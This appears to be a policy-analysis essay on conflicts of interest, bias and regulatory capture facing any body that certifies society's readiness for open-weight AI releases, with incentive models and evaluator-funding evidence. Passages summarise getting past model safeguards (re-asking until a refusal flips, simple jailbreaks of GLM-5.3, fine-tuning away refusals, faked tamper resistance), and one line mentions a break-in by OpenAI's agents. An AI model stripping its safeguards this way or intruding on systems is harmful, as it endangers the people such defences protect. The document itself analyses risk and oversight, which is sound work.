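# Conflicts of interest and capture in certifying that society is ready for the release of capable AI models

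## What a readiness certifier would decide, and who might do it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through the developer's app or interface. Open-weight models are not fully open source, because developers mostly keep the training data and training process private, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. Open-weight models are popular because they are cheap, a hospital or bank can run them without sending data to anyone, and safety researchers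 can examine their internal workings.

Capable AI models can help people do harm, and some are now good at hacking. Several writers therefore want the release of the strongest models to depend on the state of the world's defences as well as on the model. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, for instance, proposes deciding whether a given model can be released safely under current conditions. Society is ready for a release, in this sense, when its defences can keep the resulting harm within an accepted limit. A readiness certifier would be any public or private body whose judgement of readiness a release depended on.

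### Why the decision is final

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use two of its closed models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order worked because the only copies in use were on servers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can switch off published weights this way, because people copy them, pass them on and run them on private machines that no one monitors. A certifier who approves an open-weight release by mistake therefore cannot reverse it.

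Publication also removes most of a model's safeguards. The developer can no longer screen requests, watch for abuse or ban users once the model runs on somebody else's computer. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but a user can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. A small number of harmful examples is enough, according to Tse and colleagues, and an attacker can even get the model to write them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the motive for this. However, one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everybody else.

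Simpler methods are often enough to get past a model's safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when testers asked again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their remark that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models deserves somewhat less weight. Their finding about GLM-5.3 is consistent with what AISI saw in other open models.

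A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Moonshot took a step in this direction in October 2026, when it reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Tse and colleagues rate filtering training data among the most durable defences available, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the best-known evidence for its durability. The researchers rewrote an unfiltered model's parameters so that it behaved exactly as before but responded differently to further training. With few resources, they reproduced the resistance to tampering that earlier work had credited to filtering. Until this dispute is resolved, a certifier would have to assume that a determined group can get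 the model to do anything its weights make possible.

### What the model lets people do, and whether defences can absorb it

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, a US developer of open-weight models, divides the release decision into whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready. Tse and colleagues make much the same division. In their framework, the risk a release creates depends on the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which it runs. Societal resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A release is unacceptable when the risk exceeds the resilience, so the same model could be unacceptable this year and acceptable next year without any change to its weights.

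Most of these defences are mundane. Software makers find flaws and release patches. Companies that make DNA to order can check requested sequences to stop anyone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. Incident response teams detect attacks, contain them and restore systems.

Cybersecurity shows how the two halves of the judgement differ. There are decent measurements for the model's half. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed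 ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Other measurements are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in October. It comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. For general ability, Epoch AI, the research group where Barry works, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. AISI warns that its figure covers only cyber, and that it cannot predict whether open models will repeat the big jump that closed models made in April 2026. With those caveats, a certifier would have measurements to debate.

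AISI describes the lag as preparation time, a few months in which defenders who can use the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. A certifier would also have to judge whether a few months is enough, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for around $1,000 in computing. Mozilla can perhaps shorten the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it, but a browser that updates itself is already close to the best case for patching, and plenty of hospital equipment is close to the worst. To decide whether society was ready for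 GLM-5.3, a certifier would have to choose, without a benchmark to settle it, whose software and whose speed of repair to count.

The same evidence can support opposite verdicts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model at the time, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which looks like a society getting ready. But Resilient Cyber's *The Receipts Are In* reports that in about a month the project disclosed 530 serious bugs to the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software, and that some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. Fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. Experts also disagree on the remedy. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant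 to get flaws fixed faster, while SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?* advises defenders to stop trying to out-patch machines.

A little arithmetic shows how much rides on the soft part. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy of giving defenders a model first and publishing it later. The head start is worth something only if defenders put their protections in place before the public release, and also before serious attackers obtain a comparable model some other way. Let defenders finish at an average rate μ per year, let attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and let τ be the length of the window in years. If both waiting times are exponential (the chance of finishing in the next week never changes), the probability that defenders get there in time is

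μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, an average wait of about 1.05 years. With a window of half a year, which is within AISI's range, the head start works 74% of the time if defenders need three months on average, and 32% of the time if they need a year. The model under review and the window are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the guess about defenders. Commey's rates are also assumptions, chosen for illustration, but a certifier would need some such guess and would have little evidence for it.

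Thinking Machines lists how to measure ecosystem readiness among its unanswered questions. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement over a separate test for each factor. That may well be sensible when the factors interact this much, but it also gives the certifier more discretion, which allows bias to affect the decision without anyone falsifying a result.

### Nobody does this job now

No body now certifies readiness. Today's evaluators judge models, and sometimes developers' safety practices, but not society. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI (formerly CAISI, now CAISSI) ranked GLM-5.2 against other models, concluding that it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still well behind the strongest closed American ones. The centre also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK's AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of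 Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published four days before the weights were due out, reports that the model reached step 17 of a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one run out of ten. The two institutes note that the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the test leaves out the defences that a readiness certifier would have to judge.

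Even the testing of models has gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the voluntary US testing framework leaves out open models. The testing agreements between the US centre and the big laboratories cover cyber, biological and chemical misuse, but the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* finds no apparent plan to measure systematically how models respond to other requests for help with terrorism.

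So developers decide for themselves. Z.ai chose to let vetted security partners try GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access, then published the weights. Z.ai also co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which cites this release as an example of good practice. Thinking Machines was more thorough than most with its model Inkling. It brought in four outside organisations and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, to see what a copy without safeguards could do. It then concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond what existing open models already pose, partly because defenders are already contending with models at that level. But that doesn't show that defenders are coping, and if each model is compared only with recent releases, a long series of small increases in risk can be approved without anyone assessing the total.

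### Who might do it

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares governments, their contractors, grant-funded third parties and AI companies as designers of tests, and identifies conflicts of interest as a key problem when companies assess their own models. Five candidates could plausibly certify readiness.

A government institute such as AISI could draw on secret intelligence about attackers and would have public authority. It would also answer to ministers who may want their country's AI industry to win.

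A licensed private verifier would be a firm that the state approves to check developers. California now has a law for this. Such a firm could hire quickly and pay well, most likely out of fees from the companies it checks.

Nonprofit evaluators already have some of the skills a certifier would need. FAR.AI, for example, tested whether Inkling helps with weapons and hacking. But these evaluators depend on donors for money and on developers for access.

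An industry body like the Frontier Model Forum, which the large laboratories set up, would know the technology best, but its members would be judging one another's products.

An international panel would be harder for any single government to steer. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which called for shared risk thresholds in its preliminary report in July 2026. But advising on thresholds is very different from ruling on a particular model by a deadline.

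Five things could bias the judgement of any candidate certifier: payment by the developers whose models it judges, dependence on evidence those developers supply, movement of staff between developers and evaluators, governments' preference for their own companies, and pressure from both open-model advocates and incumbents, the established developers who gain when a rival's release is late or costly. The mix depends on the candidate. A tax-funded institute, for example, would not rely on developers' fees but would be exposed to its government's preference for domestic companies.

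### Too early or too late

Publication can't be undone, but Commey's model shows why delaying it isn't necessarily safe either. Withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence service can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software mostly cannot. With Commey's baseline numbers, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years, so withholding the model gives the attackers a lead of several months. Release may still be the wrong choice, because opportunistic criminals have hardly any other way to get such a model and publication would give them nearly its full power at once. Commey compares four policies, from tight control to almost unrestricted release, and each is best under some assumptions.

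People who work on these problems disagree in this way. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the US gave up on open-weight models, other countries would still download Chinese ones, possibly with weaker safeguards.

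A strict certifier is not obviously more independent than a lenient one, because companies can gain from delay as well as from approval. A developer with a finished model wants approval now, and so do the firms waiting to build on it. A company that sells access to closed models benefits if a free rival is delayed by six months. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 may be entirely correct, but it also suits Anthropic's interests. A framework that leaves the final judgement flexible likewise suits Z.ai's.

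## Conflict of interest, bias and capture: three different things

Someone could distrust Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 on the basis of any of three claims. The first is that Anthropic had a commercial reason to skew its judgement, which is a conflict of interest. The second is that its researchers did skew their judgement, perhaps without noticing, which is bias. The third is that Anthropic worked to make a government hold back a rival's model, succeeded, and left the public worse off, which would be capture. Anyone can establish the conflict of interest by looking at what Anthropic sells, but the claims of bias and capture need separate evidence.

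### A risk, not a finding of guilt

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest*, described it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The job determines the primary interest, which for a doctor is the patient's health and for a readiness certifier would be a correct judgement of readiness. Secondary interests include income, reputation and friendships. Thompson saw nothing shameful in most of them, and some are part of the work, since an evaluator needs income to hire staff.

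Because the definition concerns conditions, a certifier can have a conflict and still reach the right answer every time. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, later defined a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. Thompson's "tends" might suggest that the influence usually happens, whereas the committee's definition requires only a risk of it.

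Conflict rules can therefore work in advance. A judge steps aside from a relative's trial without anyone having to prove that the judge would cheat. This matters a great deal for open weights, because proof of bias after a release would come too late.

Most conflict-of-interest rules deal with money because, according to Thompson, it is easier to assess objectively than other interests, not because it does more harm. A certifier could follow these rules fully and still have other interests, such as ambition, loyalty and friendship.

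### How honest people become biased

A judgement is biased when an interest has shifted it away from what the same person would have concluded from the same evidence without that interest. Bias is hard to prove in a single case because nobody can observe what that other conclusion would have been.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, studied auditors, who are hired by the companies whose books they check. They think deliberate corruption is the exception, although economists had mostly modelled auditors as choosing between an honest audit and collusion. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine other evidence more harshly, even when they are trying to be fair. They call this gradual process "moral seduction".

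Auditors are prone to bias partly because they only approve or reject accounts that somebody else has written, and people are more willing to endorse another person's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. A certifier that reviewed a developer's own case for release would be in much the same position.

An auditor's commitment to past decisions also builds over time. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor doesn't object, because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the fourth year the auditor and client are hiding the problem together. A certifier that had approved one borderline model would find it similarly awkward to refuse a slightly stronger one six months later.

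This four-year story is a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to sign off on the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Research on whether consulting fees bias auditors was also divided when Moore and colleagues wrote. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) provides more direct support. In its experiments, affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

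If so, investigators who look for an incriminating email will often find nothing, because an auditor who sincerely believes a slanted opinion has nothing incriminating to write. US securities regulators searched for such an email at hearings on auditors in 2000, and industry lobbyists replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted. Moore and colleagues add that accountability can worsen bias when auditors answer to a client or boss whose wishes are obvious. It helps more for auditors to answer to experts whom they respect and whose views they cannot guess.

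### Why disclosure can make advice worse

The most popular remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that people can discount the advice accordingly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment that tested whether people manage to do this.

The 147 participants were students who acted as advisors or guessers. Over six rounds, advisors examined jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. Guessers received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, and guessed its value. The experimenters always paid guessers for accuracy. They paid some advisors when the guess was accurate and others when it was too high. Half the guessers whose advisors were paid for high guesses learned of this from a note in large type below the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

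| Average per jar | Advisor wants accuracy | Advisor wants high guesses, not disclosed | Advisor wants high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. Guessers marked it down by less than $2.50 more than they did without disclosure, and that difference was not statistically significant. Their errors grew by $1.55. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, but only because the high and low misses happened to cancel out.

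Cain suggests that advisors may exaggerate more because they expect their audience to discount the advice. They may also feel that it is acceptable to mislead an audience that has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. Guessers find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. In another study, Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the US population that was 50% too high or too low, and told some of them that its source was trying to mislead them in that direction. The warning made no significant difference.

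A flaw in the jar experiment was that everyone tended to underestimate the value of the coins, so inflated advice sometimes moved guesses closer to the truth. Cain therefore ran a second study with 261 people, which used local house prices, provided better information and kept the same advisor in every round. For houses that had sold for about $190,000, advisors with undisclosed conflicts suggested an average of $236,137, while those with disclosed conflicts suggested $255,394. Disclosure affected people's earnings in a similar way to the first study.

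Other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can undo the damage disclosure does. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) tests sanctions in particular. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) replies that the favourable experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the advisor is lying on purpose, whereas in fields like medicine the bias is mostly unintentional. Cain is defending his own result, but the objection seems right for a readiness certifier, whose staff would probably believe their verdicts. A verdict of "ready" is also harder to discount than a price, because a reader who learns that the developer paid for it can't adjust it by a percentage and has to either rely on it or redo the assessment.

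### What counts as capture

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, gave the theory of capture its best-known form in a 1971 article. The state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so every industry has reasons to want its help. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for its benefit. His classic examples were state weight limits for trucks and occupational licensing. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. For open weights, the theory would predict that established companies end up supporting a certifier because it keeps rivals out.

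Stigler also thought that one could deduce the purpose of a regulation from its effects: find out who gained and you know who it was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this has done a lot of damage. Every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To show it, a critic needs

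- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to prove it wrong,
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

A motive to capture a regulator doesn't prove that capture happened. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by an interested party. Even for their best American candidate for capture, the board that controlled airlines' entry into the market, there is not enough proof that the airlines caused the policy.

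Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public gets less from regulation than it should, but still more than it would get from none. Under strong capture, it would be better to abolish the regulation or start over. The industry can also work to loosen rules, which they call corrosive capture. A readiness certifier could face pressure both to loosen its requirements and to tighten them.

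Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases, and it would probably miss more in AI certification. A certifier might rule on only a few models a year, so a repeated pattern would take a long time to appear, and one bad approval could do the harm. They also demand a definite account of the public interest. In practice, this means that unless somebody writes down the accepted limit on harm beforehand, nobody will be able to show that the certifier departed from it, or to clear the certifier of that charge.

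*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes influence that this standard would often miss. US bank regulators spent years loosening rules in ways that banks wanted. Many of those decisions were defensible at the time, and a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad. Kwak suggests that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circles. In 2010, a regulator's employee who worked on site at a big bank told one of the bank's executives, "No, I'm one of you," after he mistook the employee for a visitor from a new consumer protection bureau.

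Kwak calls this cultural capture, though he accepts that it isn't necessarily capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. It's nearly impossible to prove, because there are always several explanations for a person's beliefs. The same mechanism can favour the other side. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. An evaluator whose friends all worry about AI catastrophe might likewise find a warning easier to believe than a reassurance.

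Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply these theories to AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They define capture as industry influence on policymakers leading to a policy outcome against the public interest. Their list of 15 channels for that influence includes Kwak's, along with pressure on private bodies that do a regulator's work, such as auditors. A private readiness certifier would be one of these bodies. They stress that industry influence is often useful, because companies have expertise that officials lack, and that it becomes capture only when the outcome is against the public interest.

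Wei and colleagues also interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering attention towards some problems and supplying the default standards and measurements. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine the selective release of information. Seven mentioned status, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts worried mostly about regulation that is absent, weak or too focused on certain goals, whereas "regulatory capture" in AI debates usually means Stigler's version, in which incumbents welcome strict rules. None of the experts represented industry. The counts show which channels the experts named, not how often those channels changed a decision, so they are useful mainly as a list of channels to check.

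### Three awkward cases

Suppose an evaluator agrees with a developer that society is ready for a model, and is right. There is no capture, because the decision served the public, even though it also pleased the developer. If the developer paid for the review, the evaluator still had a conflict of interest. It may also have been biased, since an evaluator that always finds in favour of the client will be right whenever the client is. One correct verdict is weak evidence of how the evaluator would treat a model that wasn't safe to release.

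A former employee who gave up all equity before joining a certifier is harder to classify. The most obvious financial conflict is gone, but the employee may still hope to return, have close friends at the company, or have spent five years building the safety system now under review. Each of these is a secondary interest in Thompson's sense, and Kwak would expect the friendships to matter. An employee who left after a quarrel could instead be biased against the company. None of this amounts to capture unless the company set out to use the connection and policy changed as a result. The certifier could reasonably keep this person off reviews of the former employer's models, but that wouldn't make the person captured.

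An agency may delay every release because nobody can blame it for a disaster that didn't happen. Such an agency has a conflict between the public's interest and its own reputation, and its decisions are consistently biased towards delay. Companies that sell closed models would welcome the delays, but they would have captured the agency only if they had worked to frighten it. If the agency became frightened without their help, reforms aimed at industry influence would not change its behaviour.

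### When a certifier would approve

A small model shows how the same self-interest can make one certifier reckless and another timid. The numbers are illustrative. Let a release bring the public a benefit B = 1 if society is ready and a loss L = 9 if it isn't, and let refusal be worth zero. If p is the probability that society is ready, release is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

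p > L / (B + L) = 0.9.

The certifier faces different stakes. It gains f by approving, whatever happens later; this could be a renewed contract or a minister's gratitude. It loses r if society was not ready and someone traces the failure to its approval, which happens with probability d. Approval is worth f − (1 − p)·d·r to the certifier, so if it thought only of itself it would approve when

p > 1 − f / (d·r).

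With r = 10, the thresholds are as follows.

| Chance of tracing a failure (d) | Certifier gains 1 by approving | Certifier gains 0.1 by approving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0 (approves everything) | 0.90 |

The agency that delays everything belongs in the right-hand column. It gains so little from approval that at d = 0.5 it waits for 98% confidence. It would then refuse a model at p = 0.95, and the public would lose 0.5 on average. A certifier with more to gain and d = 0.2 would approve a model at p = 0.6, and the public would lose 3 on average. Leniency does more harm here, but only because L is so much larger than B. Cutting f to zero doesn't solve the problem either, since the threshold then rises to 1 and the certifier never approves anything.

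Refusing release may itself harm the public, as Commey's work on withheld models suggests. If the size of that harm is C, release is right when p exceeds (L − C) / (B + L). With C = 1, the correct threshold is 0.8, which is exactly the threshold of the certifier that looked too lenient at d = 0.5. People who disagree about how much harm delay does will therefore disagree about whether a certifier is biased, even if they agree on every fact about its funding.

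For open weights, d is probably low, because investigators can't get a record from the developer of who used the model and for what, as they could with a closed model. To blame the certifier, they would have to show that the attacker used an AI model at all, identify which one (possibly after several people had modified it), show that another available model would not have done just as well, and show that the certifier should have foreseen the attack. If each step had a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, all four would succeed 24% of the time, and the certifier with f = 1 would approve at 58% confidence. A certifier could also honestly argue that a single disaster doesn't show it judged badly, since even one that approves only models at exactly p = 0.9 will be wrong one time in ten.

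In principle, a heavier penalty can make up for weak tracing. To keep the threshold at 0.9 when d = 0.2, r has to be 50 instead of 10. But a small nonprofit or a young company may go bankrupt before it loses that much. Moore and colleagues also doubt that distant, uncertain penalties can match an immediate reward. People tend to risk a bigger loss later rather than accept a certain loss now.

The model also assumes that the certifier estimates p correctly and then acts selfishly, but unconscious bias would affect the estimate itself. A conscientious certifier might apply the public's threshold of 0.9 but convince itself that p is 0.92 when an impartial reader of the same evidence would say 0.8. It would then approve the release, and the public would lose 1 on average. A bigger penalty might make that certifier recheck its work, but with the same bias.

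## Who pays the people who evaluate AI models

In the model of a certifier's incentives, f stood for whatever the certifier gains by approving a release, and money is the easiest part of f to trace. Nobody has ever paid a readiness certifier, so the evidence here is about how AI model evaluators are paid.

AI developers run most evaluations of their models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation in 75 system cards (the safety reports that developers publish about their models) to the evaluator and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about two external evaluations per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators that assess their models.

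Outside evaluators get their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Their funding is more concentrated than chance would produce, which is unsurprising because funders choose deliberately and the field is tiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives four specialised private evaluators and two government bodies as its examples. Still, anyone who wants a second opinion on a model may get it from an evaluator with the same funder as the first. Information about this funding depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may be funding more of the work than is publicly known. A simple count of evaluations also gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a two-month investigation.

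An evaluator may worry as much about displeasing whoever chose it or could drop it as about displeasing whoever pays it. Four funding arrangements are in use, and some evaluators combine them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract | The developer | The developer | Normally either side |
| Free model use, no fee | The developer supplies the models; others pay salaries | The developer decides whom to admit | Either side |
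| Philanthropy | Donors, some with stakes in developers | Donors | Donors, by not renewing |
| Government budget | Taxpayers | The government | The government |

### A contract with the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will have access comparable to an employee's. They will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation, so Accenture is putting in its own money as well as earning a fee.

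Anthropic will pay its independent evaluator directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but is paying because neither exists yet. The disclosure is candid, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

An evaluator's fee may create less of a conflict than its other business with the developer. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). The two companies also agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that designs new products around Claude. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc. A damaging finding about Claude would therefore hurt something Accenture sells, even if a government paid for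 the evaluation. If Accenture evaluated a free open-weight rival to Claude, the same interest would push it to be stricter.

In Accenture's favour, a firm of its size can afford to lose a client, which a small nonprofit often can't, and it has a reputation with other clients to protect. The contract is too new for anyone to know how Accenture will act when it finds a serious problem.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the act (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Because the developer hires the auditor, this is an issuer-pays arrangement like the one credit rating agencies work under.

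A funding contract can also restrict what an evaluator discloses about the funding. In late 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had paid for it and could see a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support only in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its model o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. In January 2025 Epoch AI said its contract had kept it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and accepted that it should have pushed harder for openness. OpenAI may have earned its score fairly, but those mathematicians could not consider its funding and access when they decided whether to contribute.

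On its *Support us* page, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It also discloses that it holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Such holdings are acceptable for a research group but probably not for a readiness certifier, because one of its verdicts might move the price of the shares it held.

### Free models but no money

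METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes, METR's founder, described an earlier, looser policy in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR was then open to gifts from individual lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of the conflicting incentives METR faced.

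Her other example still applies. Developers give METR what it calls a significant amount of free use of their models, for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that disliked a METR report couldn't cut anyone's salary, but it could make METR's work more expensive by ending that free use. METR could raise the money to pay the normal price for a model already on sale. But an unreleased model has no normal price, so METR needs the developer to grant access no matter how much money METR raises.

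Refusing the companies' money can also make it harder to hire. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, especially given how fast pay at AI companies is rising. An evaluator with more independent funding may have fewer people able to find a model's problems, and a certifier would face the same trade-off.

### Donors with stakes in developers

Evaluators such as METR need funding, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks that philanthropic money only makes the conflict of interest less direct. He charted the money and staff that connect AI companies to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants those companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up and support the evaluators. He asks how people would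 feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build his charts and invites corrections, so individual links need checking. Some of those involving METR hold up. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the sources of its donations, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 through that fund in 2025, including $428,000 in matching funds. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter, reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The newsletter needs to be read with care because it describes one sum of $336 million in two incompatible ways, but Tallinn's part in that round is well known. So money from an early Anthropic investor has reached an organisation that evaluates Anthropic.

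But METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its donor list doesn't include amounts, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how much METR depends on any one of them.

Bak-Coleman expects some to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former AI company employees have sold their shares. He answers that his point is the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the individuals intend. The first reply has some force, since a donor who has given shares away no longer gets richer when the company does. But the charity that holds the shares still gains, as do the organisations that hope for its grants. Bak-Coleman also borrows a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would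 trust an assessment materially less. METR wrote the test for staff who work on an assessment. Applying it to donors, as Bak-Coleman does, seems fair, although METR never promised to pass it for donors.

None of this shows that a donor has changed a result, and the available examples are ambiguous. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times. That record could reflect either honest evaluation or a mild preference for Anthropic.

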